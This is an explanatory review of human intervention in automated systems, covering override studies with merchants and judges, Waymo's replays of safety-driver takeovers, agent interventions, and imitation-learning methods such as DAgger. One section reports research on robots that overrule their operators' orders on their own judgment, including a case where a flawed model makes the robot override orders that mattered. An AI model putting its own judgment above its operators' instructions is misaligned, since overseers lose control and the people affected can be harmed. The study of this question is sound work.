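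A follow-up much larger than the 2024 analysis has again found that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. There had been some reason to think this loss was fading, because *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. For the follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers and 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better performer by more than in the 2024 analysis (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).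 The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so individual entries may contain errors, but the pattern matched the earlier analysis even though the two had hardly any studies in common.

In the follow-up, combinations of people and AI performed better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but it is plausible because a person who does one part of a job is not second-guessing the machine on the rest.

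*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), by contrast, reports that people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes the gain to people who questioned the model, checked its answers for errors and relied on it to the right degree instead of simply adopting its output. So a person can improve on a fairly strong AI, but the same people might not improve on a model two years newer, for the reason given in the third row of the table.

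### Merchants and judges who overrule a recommendation

Outside the laboratory, the nearest thing to an occasional takeover is an *override*, in which a professional rejects a particular software recommendation and accepts the others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. The company's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, about 15 percent of the stores, chosen at random, followed the software, and the rest followed the merchants' decisions. Because the stores were chosen at random, those that followed the software show fairly directly what would have happened without the override.

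The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 percent. They reduced profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. One would expect a person to have information the system lacks about a new product, because there is little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need the part. Allowing overrides only for growing products would have kept the gain and avoided the loss.

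Judges are harder to study, because a judge's decision can make it impossible to observe whether it was right. When a judge in an American bail hearing overrules a recommendation to release a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, overcame this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple risk score, based on factors such as age and prior arrests, produced a recommendation in each case. The judges overruled 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of those for detention.

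The method relies on the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, so their cases show how such defendants behave when released. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate how much misconduct there would have been at any cut-off if the score alone had decided who was released. They then compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a strict judge could look skilled simply by releasing fewer people.

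On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, and 69 percent did worse than random choice, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9 percent, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the court had released everybody.

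The other 10 percent of judges did better than the score, although they overruled it about as often as their colleagues and in similar-looking cases. The difference seems to lie in how they used facts that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Years of experience didn't predict which judges did better than the score, but former police officers were less likely to do so.

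The better judges had a higher q because they chose to overrule recommendations that were more likely to be wrong. A court that measured only how often its judges overruled the score couldn't have distinguished the two groups.

### Finding out what the system would have done

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done, just as nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Counterfactual simulation* replays the recorded event to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel.

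The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment the operator took over. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the version of the driving software the car was running and works out the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. It then checks whether that path crosses another road user's recorded path. An overlap doesn't prove a crash would have happened, because other people might have reacted differently. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two collide in the simulation, though the driver behind would probably have braked. Where paths overlap, the simulation therefore replaces the other road user's recorded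 movements with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

In simulations without the operator's takeover, the car made no contact more than 99.9 percent of the time, so almost all takeovers were needless. The count includes every time the automation was switched off, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety, so the high share doesn't mean the operators were overcautious. In 27 cases, or about one for every 226,000 miles, the simulation did end in contact. In two other events, the car made contact after the operator had taken over, and the simulated outcome without the takeover was somewhat worse. Of the eight actual or simulated events severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle, five were simulated.

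On this evidence the operators prevented real collisions, but the numbers depend on how the simulations model human responses. In one simulation, a vehicle comes the wrong way down the road late at night, and the Waymo car brakes to a stop before the other vehicle hits it at 29 miles an hour. The crash happens because Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react. For simplicity, they also modeled a single human response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. They describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

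The method can also show that an intervention caused harm. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View, California, who took control in 2018 when a car on the left moved abruptly towards the vehicle. The driver moved into the right-hand lane without noticing a motorcycle passing there, and the rider went to hospital after the collision. According to Engadget (2018), Waymo's simulation indicated that the software would have slowed down and avoided the collision. If so, the takeover was unnecessary and led to the injury, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an interest in the result.

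Waymo never treated such replays as sufficient. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects judging readiness by simulation alone or actual driving alone, and describes braking tests on a closed course to check that the simulated car behaves like the real one. Waymo also added each takeover to a library of situations for testing later software. By 2022 these tests included thousands of scenarios, drawn from roads, test tracks and invented events, which the company could run within hours. Waymo (2022) used them to compare its software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger, and reported that the software did as well or better. The 2020 replays simulated what the software would have done if the operator had not taken over, so they can't be made for a car with nobody at the wheel. The NIEON comparison instead simulates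 what an ideal human driver would do in the software's place.

Software agents allow a more direct comparison because they can restart the same task from identical conditions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) pairs runs of the same task with and without interventions. In the paper's terms, an intervention that turns a failure into a success is a *recovery*, and one that turns a success into a failure is a *disruption*. If r is the share of failures that are recovered and b is the share of successes that are disrupted, intervening raises the success rate only when the agent's failure rate without intervention is above b / (r + b).

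This is the earlier condition in another form, but it also accounts for a problem that the example of the invented monitor left out: an intervention at the right moment often fails to fix the problem. As the paper's title indicates, predicting failures well doesn't guarantee being able to prevent them. In one set of runs, interventions rescued 7 tasks and spoiled 11. A model called GLM failed 85.3 percent of its tasks when left alone, above a threshold of 74 percent, and interventions helped it or made no difference. A 74 percent threshold means that interventions were nearly three times as likely to spoil a success as to rescue a failure.

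### An alert that made people wait

If needless interventions cause so much of the harm, a designer might try to reduce them directly. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) accidentally found a way to do this. At Coventry University, 24 participants watched video from three, five, seven or nine automated cars at a time and decided which of them needed a remote driver. The cars sometimes stopped, mostly for ordinary reasons such as traffic lights. Some stops were meant to prompt a call for help, as when a car did not move after the light turned green.

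A timer showed how long each car had been standing still, and a short message gave the reason. After ten seconds the border of the video turned amber. Bogg and Birrell left the amber border out for one long stop near the end of each trial. Participants intervened more often without it, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more cars in trouble. The instructions may explain the result, because they said amber meant the car had stopped but was expected to move again. Participants may therefore have found the border reassuring and suspected a fault when it was missing from a car that had clearly been standing for a while.

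Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stayed stopped (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of all needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and which participants couldn't see. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a bias towards action, in which doing something feels more responsible than waiting. The car's messages had a stronger effect than the length of the stop. Participants provided help 92 percent of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't.

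This was a small experiment with videos, and since the stop without an alert always came last, fatigue or impatience may account for part of the effect. But the trade-off is real, because the alert also suppressed some of the interventions that were needed. The invented monitor illustrates when an alert is worth using. Suppose an alert reduces needless interventions from 0.5 to 0.1 percent but also makes the monitor miss 20 errors in 100 instead of 10. If each missed error does as much harm as a bad intervention, total harms fall from 112 to about 42. If each missed error does ten times as much harm, the total rises from about 202 units to 222, and the monitor is better without the alert.

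### When a robot should follow an order

So far the person's action has replaced the system's. A system could instead treat an intervention as evidence of what the person wants and decide whether to follow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is better than obeying.

In the model, the person and the robot want the same outcome. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either takes it or chooses another. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its *features*, such as how long or bumpy a route is. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders. The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they usually order the best action but sometimes order a worse one. The probability that they order a given action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and a larger β makes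 the orders more random.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's *autonomy advantage* as how much more value it obtains, on average, than it would by doing what the person said. They prove that a robot that estimates the weights from all past orders and acts on its best estimate never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. Over time, the learning robot comes to follow an order only when the order is the best action available. A more erratic person makes the eventual advantage larger but slower to appear, because erratic orders carry less information.

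Many orders together reveal more about what the operator wants than the latest one does. For example, a delivery robot might have a short, a middle and a long route to a customer. In 100 deliveries, the operator orders the short route 80 times and the middle one 20 times by mistake. A robot that works out that the operator prefers short routes, and always takes the shortest, gets all 100 deliveries right, while a robot that follows every order gets 80 right.

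All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose the operator ordered the middle route on the 20 afternoons when children were leaving a school on the short route, and the robot's model has a feature for length but none for children. The robot can't distinguish those orders from slips, so it takes the short route past the school every time. It gets 80 deliveries right, while the obedient robot gets 100, and its 20 errors fall on the days when the order mattered most.

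In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found the same reversal. Robots that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too rarely and could end up with a negative advantage. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still ended up with a positive advantage. Misjudging how erratic the person was had less serious effects. It made no difference to a robot that used the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable, but it could mislead the robot that would be optimal under a correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

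Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order at first (for ten orders in their simulations) and checks whether each order, on its own, would be the best choice under some set of weights. If length is the only feature in the robot's model, an order to take the middle route fails the check, because a person who likes short routes would choose the shortest and a person who likes long routes would choose the longest. If too many orders fail, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Robots that used this test did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete. An order given by mistake can also fail the check, so the test will sometimes keep a robot obedient unnecessarily, but Milli and colleagues want robots to err toward obedience for now.

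The test can only detect behaviour that occurs in response to the first few orders. If the robot starts work during the school holidays, the operator has no reason to order the middle route, so the robot passes and would then begin to overrule the operator on the first afternoon of term.

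## Learning from an operator's recordings and learning from labels

A robot that infers what its operator wants from orders needs a model of the operator, and it can go badly wrong if the model leaves something out. *Imitation learning* needs less because it trains a policy to reproduce the actions an expert takes or recommends, without modelling why the expert prefers them. The expert can supply those actions by operating the system while it records, or by labelling states that the system reached under its own control. A recorded action and a label take different amounts of the expert's time, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when each is the better use of that time.

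### Copying the operator

*Behaviour cloning* is imitation learning from recordings of an expert operating the system, without asking the expert anything further. Suppose an operator drives the grocery robot through 50 deliveries. At every step the robot stores what it observed and what the operator did, such as a camera image and a slight left turn. Engineers pool these pairs and choose a *policy class*, the set of policies that training can pick from. This is usually one neural network with all possible settings of its weights.

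Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising the *log loss*, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all the recorded pairs. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gives the operator's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

Finally, the engineers test the policy on recordings they kept back. They measure ε, the share of steps at which the policy picks a different action from the operator's. An ε of 0.001 would be excellent for a program that sorts photographs, because a wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next. It may not be for a robot, because each action affects what the robot sees next.

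### How small errors compound

A good operator keeps the robot in the middle of the pavement, so nearly all the recordings show it there. If a policy trained on these recordings steers slightly too far towards the kerb, the camera image differs a little from anything in them. This makes another error more likely, and that error takes the robot closer to the edge. No recording shows how to steer back from there, because the operator never had to.

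Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the policy's error rates at the first step, the second step and so on, measured in the states the operator reaches, with ε as their average. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the operator would have done, so it is still in a state the operator could have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. From that step on, the recordings may be no help at all, and in the worst case the policy pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Adding up over the steps gives

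extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, or a tenth of the worst possible loss in a run. A policy can reach this bound if all its errors fall on the first step, because an average error rate of 0.001 then allows a 10 percent chance of going wrong at once and losing all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, the expected loss is about 5. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound.

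More recordings of the same kind may not help much. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a person's recorded laps. The track floats in space, and adding laps didn't reduce the number of times the kart fell off. The person's laps were all very similar, and none showed how to recover from the program's mistakes.

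### Labelling the states the policy reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the policy make its mistakes:

1. The expert operates the system, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and the system stores the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
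4. The engineers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in a final test.

When the grocery robot drifts to the kerb in step 2, the expert labels that state with the correct action, steering back, and the next policy can learn from that example. The expert doesn't need to be present during the run, because the policy carries out its own action whatever the label. In an optional variant, the expert also controls the robot for a share of the steps, which shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better one would never reach.

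The mathematical guarantee depends on the *recovery cost*, μ, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert takes over from the next step. If the robot turns into the wrong street and an expert would need ten steps to get it back, that mistake adds about 10. If it rolls in front of a lorry, the expert can do nothing afterwards, and μ is close to the cost of the whole run.

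Ross and colleagues derive the bound by imagining a series of runs in which the policy acts first and the expert finishes, with the policy keeping control for one step longer in each run. The extra step changes the cost only if the policy picks a wrong action at that step, and then by at most μ. Going from full expert control to full policy control takes T of these extra steps. If the policy errs at an average rate of ε in the states it reaches itself, its cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most μTε.

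| Bound on extra cost, with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | T²ε | 10 |
| Labels, μ = 1 | μTε | 0.1 |
| Labels, μ = 10 | μTε | 1 |
| Labels, μ = 100 | μTε | 10 |

The table overstates the case for labels because it uses ε for two different measurements. Behaviour cloning has to reach an error rate of 0.001 only on the operator's clean runs, while DAgger has to reach it on the states the policy gets into, including difficult ones near the kerb. A policy class that can reach 0.001 on the operator's runs may not be able to reach it on those states.

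The guarantee for DAgger also requires a *no-regret* training method, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in the class, chosen with hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to μT. With only a few runs per round, their proof requires on the order of μ²T² rounds, which is a million for T = 100 and μ = 10.

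In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. The kart program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never did after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned policy would get stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed what to do from so close. With labels, the policy eventually learned to get free.

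A third experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter, shows that DAgger's benefit depends on how much each prediction affects the next step. A mistake could affect the next prediction only through the predicted identity of the previous letter, and DAgger raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

### Counting whole recordings

The gap between T² and T was the main theoretical argument for asking the expert to label the policy's own states. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this gap comes from how the older analysis treats errors. The T²ε bound is still correct for a policy with a given ε, but the paper examines how good a policy one gets from n recordings.

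They count the runs that contain a mistake instead of averaging mistakes over steps. Suppose the operator always acts the same way in the same state, and imagine the operator and the policy starting a delivery under identical conditions. They stay together until the first step at which they disagree. The chance that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, and the operator's recordings are a fair guide to it even though the policy will later drift. If a run can score at most R, a run with a disagreement loses at most R. For a class of B policies that includes the operator's own, training with the log loss on n recordings gives

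shortfall of order R × log B / n

The length of the run now matters only through any effect it has on R or B, whereas the older analysis had an extra factor of T.

Foster and colleagues then proved that no method can improve on this in general, even one that asks the expert for a label at every step of every run. Their proof uses a problem with two states, two actions and a recovery cost of 1, which should suit DAgger well. In a robot version, the robot would start each day in one of two districts and stay there until evening. One of the districts comes up about once in n days. If it appears in none of the n recorded days, the policy has to guess how to behave there, and if it guesses wrong it loses a point at every step of the day. Labels don't solve this, because nobody can label a state in the rare district until the policy has been sent there, which happens as rarely as it did for the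 operator.

Experiments in simulation were consistent with this. With a walking figure and an Atari shooting game, runs could be lengthened without making the task itself harder, and the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. The shortfall did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complicated for longer strings, which requires a larger B.

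However, the result requires the same network to act at every step, as it does in almost all practical systems. With a separate policy for each step, labels regain an advantage, and μ replaces R in the bound. The result also requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy. This held by design in these experiments because the imitator had the same architecture as the expert. The kart program, a linear formula applied to an image of 25 by 19 pixels, almost certainly couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues show that when the class can only approximate the expert, the factor of T can return, which probably explains why extra laps didn't help the kart.

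In a follow-up, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that can't represent the expert's policy but can represent its *value function*, the score to expect from each action if the expert acts afterwards. For example, an expert might choose among equally good routes by some intricate habit, which the learner doesn't need to copy to get the same score. The researchers proved that such a learner can succeed by querying the expert in the states the learner reaches, whereas a method limited to recordings generally needs data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks, their method beat both behaviour cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. A small onboard model copying a skilled person plausibly has the same limitation.

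### Counting labels one at a time

Comparing the two methods by number of runs counts a run in which the expert labelled a thousand states the same as a run the expert drove. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) instead count the effort of labelling each state separately. They define C as the effort of one label divided by the effort of one recorded step, and assume that C is at least 1 because judging a state out of context takes longer than acting in it while driving.

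C can be large. An operator who steers five times a second, as in the kart game, produces 300 recorded steps a minute. A labeller who takes five seconds over each state produces 12 labels in the same time, so C is 25 if both earn the same wage. If each label takes half a minute, C is 150.

Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for a label and updates the policy before the next run. After N labels, its shortfall is at most of order μ × T × log B / N. The same money would buy CN recorded steps, or CN/T complete recordings, and putting that number into the bound of Foster and colleagues gives a shortfall of order R × T × log B / (CN). Most of the terms are common to both, and labels have the better guarantee when

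C is well below R/μ

This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result. In the example of the two districts, all thousand steps of a day show the same state, so the policy learns as much from a single label as from a recording of the entire day, and labeling the other 999 steps adds nothing.

Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and can score up to R = 1,000 points. If μ = 10, then R/μ = 100, and labels have the better guarantee even if each costs 20 or 30 times as much as a recorded step. If μ = 1,000, then R/μ = 1, and labels have no advantage at any price because C is never below 1. The table shows both cases for a budget equal to 50,000 recorded steps, with C = 5, log B = 10 and constant factors left out.

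| What the budget buys | Shortfall if μ = 10 | Shortfall if μ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 complete recordings | 200 points | 200 points |
| 10,000 labels | 10 points | 1,000 points, so no guarantee at all |

A recovery cost μ of 1,000 means that one wrong action can lose everything, and even an expert could not recover afterwards. Labels are valuable because they teach a policy to recover from mistakes, so they can't help after a fatal one. The policy must instead copy the operator closely enough never to make that mistake, and recordings show what the operator does just before the dangerous point. In most tasks on a pavement, a robot can wait or back up after a wrong turn, so μ is small for many of its decisions, but it is large for the decision to enter a road in front of traffic.

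The rule compares two guarantees, and either method may do much better than its guarantee on a particular task. Li and Zhang note that nobody has yet worked out in general how few labels could be enough. An engineer would also have to estimate μ, which is hard before seeing the policy's mistakes.

### Four simulated bodies

Li and Zhang tested the methods on four standard control tasks in which a simulated body with several joints has to move forward: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The expert was a small neural network trained beforehand, so unlike a person, it answered instantly and consistently. They repeated each experiment ten times.

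When a label cost the same as a recorded step, STAGGER's results were better and steadier than behaviour cloning's. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states. The advantage was clearer on the harder tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, than on Ant and Hopper. For Walker2D, Li and Zhang suggest that labels would still be worthwhile at three times the price of a recorded step. That ratio is much lower than the 100 in the example above, but it comes from measured performance instead of worst-case bounds.

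How the expert spread the labels across runs made a large difference. Labelling complete runs of the policy, as in the original DAgger, worked worse than giving one label per run, and in many cases worse than behaviour cloning. An early policy soon reaches a state it can't recover from, so labelling the run to the end uses hundreds of labels on nearly identical states. The disadvantage was smaller in Hopper and Walker2D, where the simulator ends the run when the body falls over. A person reviewing a robot's logs could avoid much of this wasted labelling by skipping ahead once the robot is stuck.

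### Starting from recordings and adding labels

Most engineers can use both recordings and labels. Li and Zhang also designed a method that combines them, WARM-STAGGER, which discards every policy that disagrees with the expert's recordings and then uses labels to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is roughly as good as the better of the guarantees for recordings alone and labels alone, although the proof may weaken the one for recordings by a factor of up to T.

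In one example, learning from both recordings and labels works far better than learning from either alone. An expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the car ends up on a safe slope next to the road, and the expert steers it back to the edge. A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area. The rest area has a way out, but no recording shows it because the expert never goes there.

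A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns to drive along the edge, but it eventually makes a mistake on the slope, enters the rest area and stays there until the run ends. Recordings can prevent this only if they cover almost the whole slope. A policy trained on labels alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the road. With the combined method, the policy learns to drive safely along the edge from a modest number of recordings and needs only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area.

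In a simulation with 200 states along the edge and 1,000 on the slope, behaviour cloning did poorly even when its recordings covered 80 percent of the slope. A policy that started from 800 recorded steps and then learned from labels reached a given score with far fewer expert actions than one trained on recordings or labels alone. Starting with only 200 recorded steps was not enough, because the policy still had to learn parts of the edge by falling off it.

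The cliff also shows a weakness in the R/μ rule. A slip at the edge loses nearly everything, so μ is close to its maximum and, by the rule, people should not use labels. But μ describes the worst mistake anywhere in the task, while the labels that matter here are all in a place where mistakes are easy to repair. For a delivery robot, it would be natural to record skilled operators at road crossings and label the robot's own mistakes on the pavement.

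On the four simulated bodies, combining recordings with labels brought smaller gains. Li and Zhang tried spending an eighth, a quarter or half of the budget on recordings. When a label used as much of the budget as a recorded step, the combined method roughly matched labels alone, except on Ant, where it did better. When a label used twice as much, the combined method did best on all four tasks with a suitable split. An engineer would have to choose the split before seeing the results, so the advantage in practice may be smaller.

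### Software agents that drift

The same drift affects software agents. An agent that repairs a program may take 80 turns to search the files, edit the code and run tests, and each turn's input includes everything it has done so far. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) converted agents' histories into vectors, compared them with an expert model's, and found that the gap widened as the runs went on.

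Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The expert, a larger model, labelled every turn with the action it would have taken. It also carried out some turns itself, fewer as training progressed. They tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults reported in public software projects.

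| Training method | Faults repaired, 4-billion model | Faults repaired, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the expert's successful recordings | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Matching the expert on runs made entirely by the student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the expert's in situations the student had reached on its own. With recordings alone, the difference fell at first and then rose as training continued, whereas with DAgger it fell and stayed low. Runs made entirely by the student did badly early in training, because a weak student soon reached situations where there was little worth learning. The students were much smaller than their expert and probably couldn't copy it exactly, so the gains fit the exceptions that Foster and colleagues allowed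 for. The gains also depend on labels being easy to obtain, and having a person judge every turn of thousands of long programming sessions would greatly increase C.

In the experiments by Lauffer and colleagues, the expert model took over from the student model at a random turn and finished the job. In one run, the student failed to find the fault in 29 turns, and the expert then found it and wrote a working repair. Compared with imitating complete expert runs, training on only the expert's part of the runs where the repair passed its tests gave relative gains of 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

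A label in DAgger recommends an action that nobody carries out, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The expert therefore finishes the task after a takeover, and the tests show whether the expert's actions led to a repair. Human takeovers could provide training data in a similar way.

### Wrong labels and unfinished policies

The guarantees for labels assume that every label is right. Li and Zhang require an expert who always gives the same answer in the same state and follows a policy that the learner could represent. People judging a recording can be tired or miss what the camera didn't show, and they may recommend something they wouldn't do at the controls. If a policy reproduces its labels perfectly but 1 percent of them are wrong, it errs at a rate of 0.01 however much data it has. With T = 100 and μ = 10, the bound on its extra cost is then 10, the same as for behaviour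 cloning in the first table. Random slips tend to cancel out when many people label similar states, but the policy still learns any mistake that most of them share.

Even with perfect labels, the policy can only become as good as the expert who provides them. Li and Zhang list this as a limitation, and it matters more as machines outperform people at particular tasks.

The other large assumption is that an unfinished policy can run freely. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track whenever it fell off, but a real car's first such mistake may take it into traffic. The theory also ignores the resources that runs use. STAGGER uses one label from each run, so the 10,000 labels in the earlier example would require 10,000 runs and up to ten million steps, with bad policies in the early runs. Labelling several states in each run reduces the number of runs needed, but not what each one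 involves. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that real runs use up equipment and energy and often need people to supervise or reset the robot, and that a failure may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue.

Engineers can run the early rounds in simulation, if the simulator is realistic enough that the policy makes the same mistakes there as it would in the real world. They can also start from recordings, as in the cliff example, so that the policy is already competent when it first acts alone. On public roads they have usually put a safety driver in the car, who has to watch for long periods and take over in a hurry, as in live control, until the policy no longer needs one. Collecting new states gets easier once the system is good enough to be in service, because a fleet that already completes most of its deliveries produces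 states to label every day, on journeys the company would have made anyway.

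## How well people label what they do not control

A fleet that produces new states every day helps only if someone can label them correctly. Anyone who watches a recording of a delivery robot rolling into traffic can easily mark that it should have stayed on the pavement. But DAgger needs *action labels*, which specify the exact action the robot should have taken, such as a turn of 1.2 degrees. A person who steers well may still be bad at specifying the angle of the turn.

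### Naming a command without seeing its effect

An operator rarely knows in advance how far to push the stick. They push, see the robot turn too little, and push harder, all within a second or so. A labeller can't adjust this way because the recording shows only the result of the robot's own action, so they have to imagine what the turn they marked would have done.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared operating with labelling on a robot arm that had to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Ten Berkeley students familiar with robotics each gave 20 demonstrations by operating the arm with a game controller. Each then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 runs made by the policy. To label a run, they watched video of it at half speed and used a mouse to set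 how far the arm should rotate and extend, while an overlay showed the size of the command.

Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60 percent of tests, compared with about 40 percent for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs.

Laskey and colleagues suspected two causes of the 20-point gap. The half-trained policy got the arm into positions that needed complicated recoveries, such as backing out, which may be harder to learn. The students may also have labelled badly. To test this, the researchers asked five of them to operate the arm for five runs and then reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The two sets of commands had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension, where 1 would be a perfect match. The policy's odd mistakes can't explain the mismatch, because the students had just made these runs themselves. Switching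 from a controller to a mouse might explain some of it. The study doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the gap.

### Perfect labels and limited models

Laskey and colleagues also used a program as the expert, which removed the human difficulty. In 100 random grid worlds, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares, and each move had a 16 percent chance of going astray. When the robot's model was a linear classifier, which was too simple to represent the expert's policy, labels worked better than demonstrations. When it was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. This was still true when the researchers made 30 percent of the labels random, although both methods then needed more data. The result fits what Foster and colleagues later proved about learners that can represent their expert.

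However, more labels don't always help, even if every one is correct. Laskey and colleagues constructed a case that works like a car meeting three forks in a row, with a model that can only turn left at every fork or right at every fork. The expert turns left each time, but in a quarter of runs the car slips onto the right-hand road at the first fork, and from there the best choice is to turn right at both remaining forks. Always turning left is the better policy, averaging half a mistake per run, while always turning right averages one.

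Suppose training starts from a single demonstration in which the car slips. The expert's actions are left, right, right, so the model learns to turn right. Every later run then goes down the right-hand road, where the expert again answers left, right, right, so each new batch of labels trains the model to keep turning right, which is the worse policy. Training on more demonstrations alone would eventually correct this, because the car stays on the left-hand road in three out of four of them. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because it compares the policy with the best one for the states it visited, and turning right is the best policy on the right-hand road.

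The chance of getting stuck is 1 in 4 after one initial demonstration, 1 in 256 after four and less than one in a million after 20, so a modest number of demonstrations nearly removes this risk. A model that could tell the forks apart would avoid it too. But the case limits the advice to use labels when the learner can't copy the expert. Labels can make things worse if the expert's usual route is simple enough for the learner but the places the learner strays into are not.

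### Later versions of the comparison

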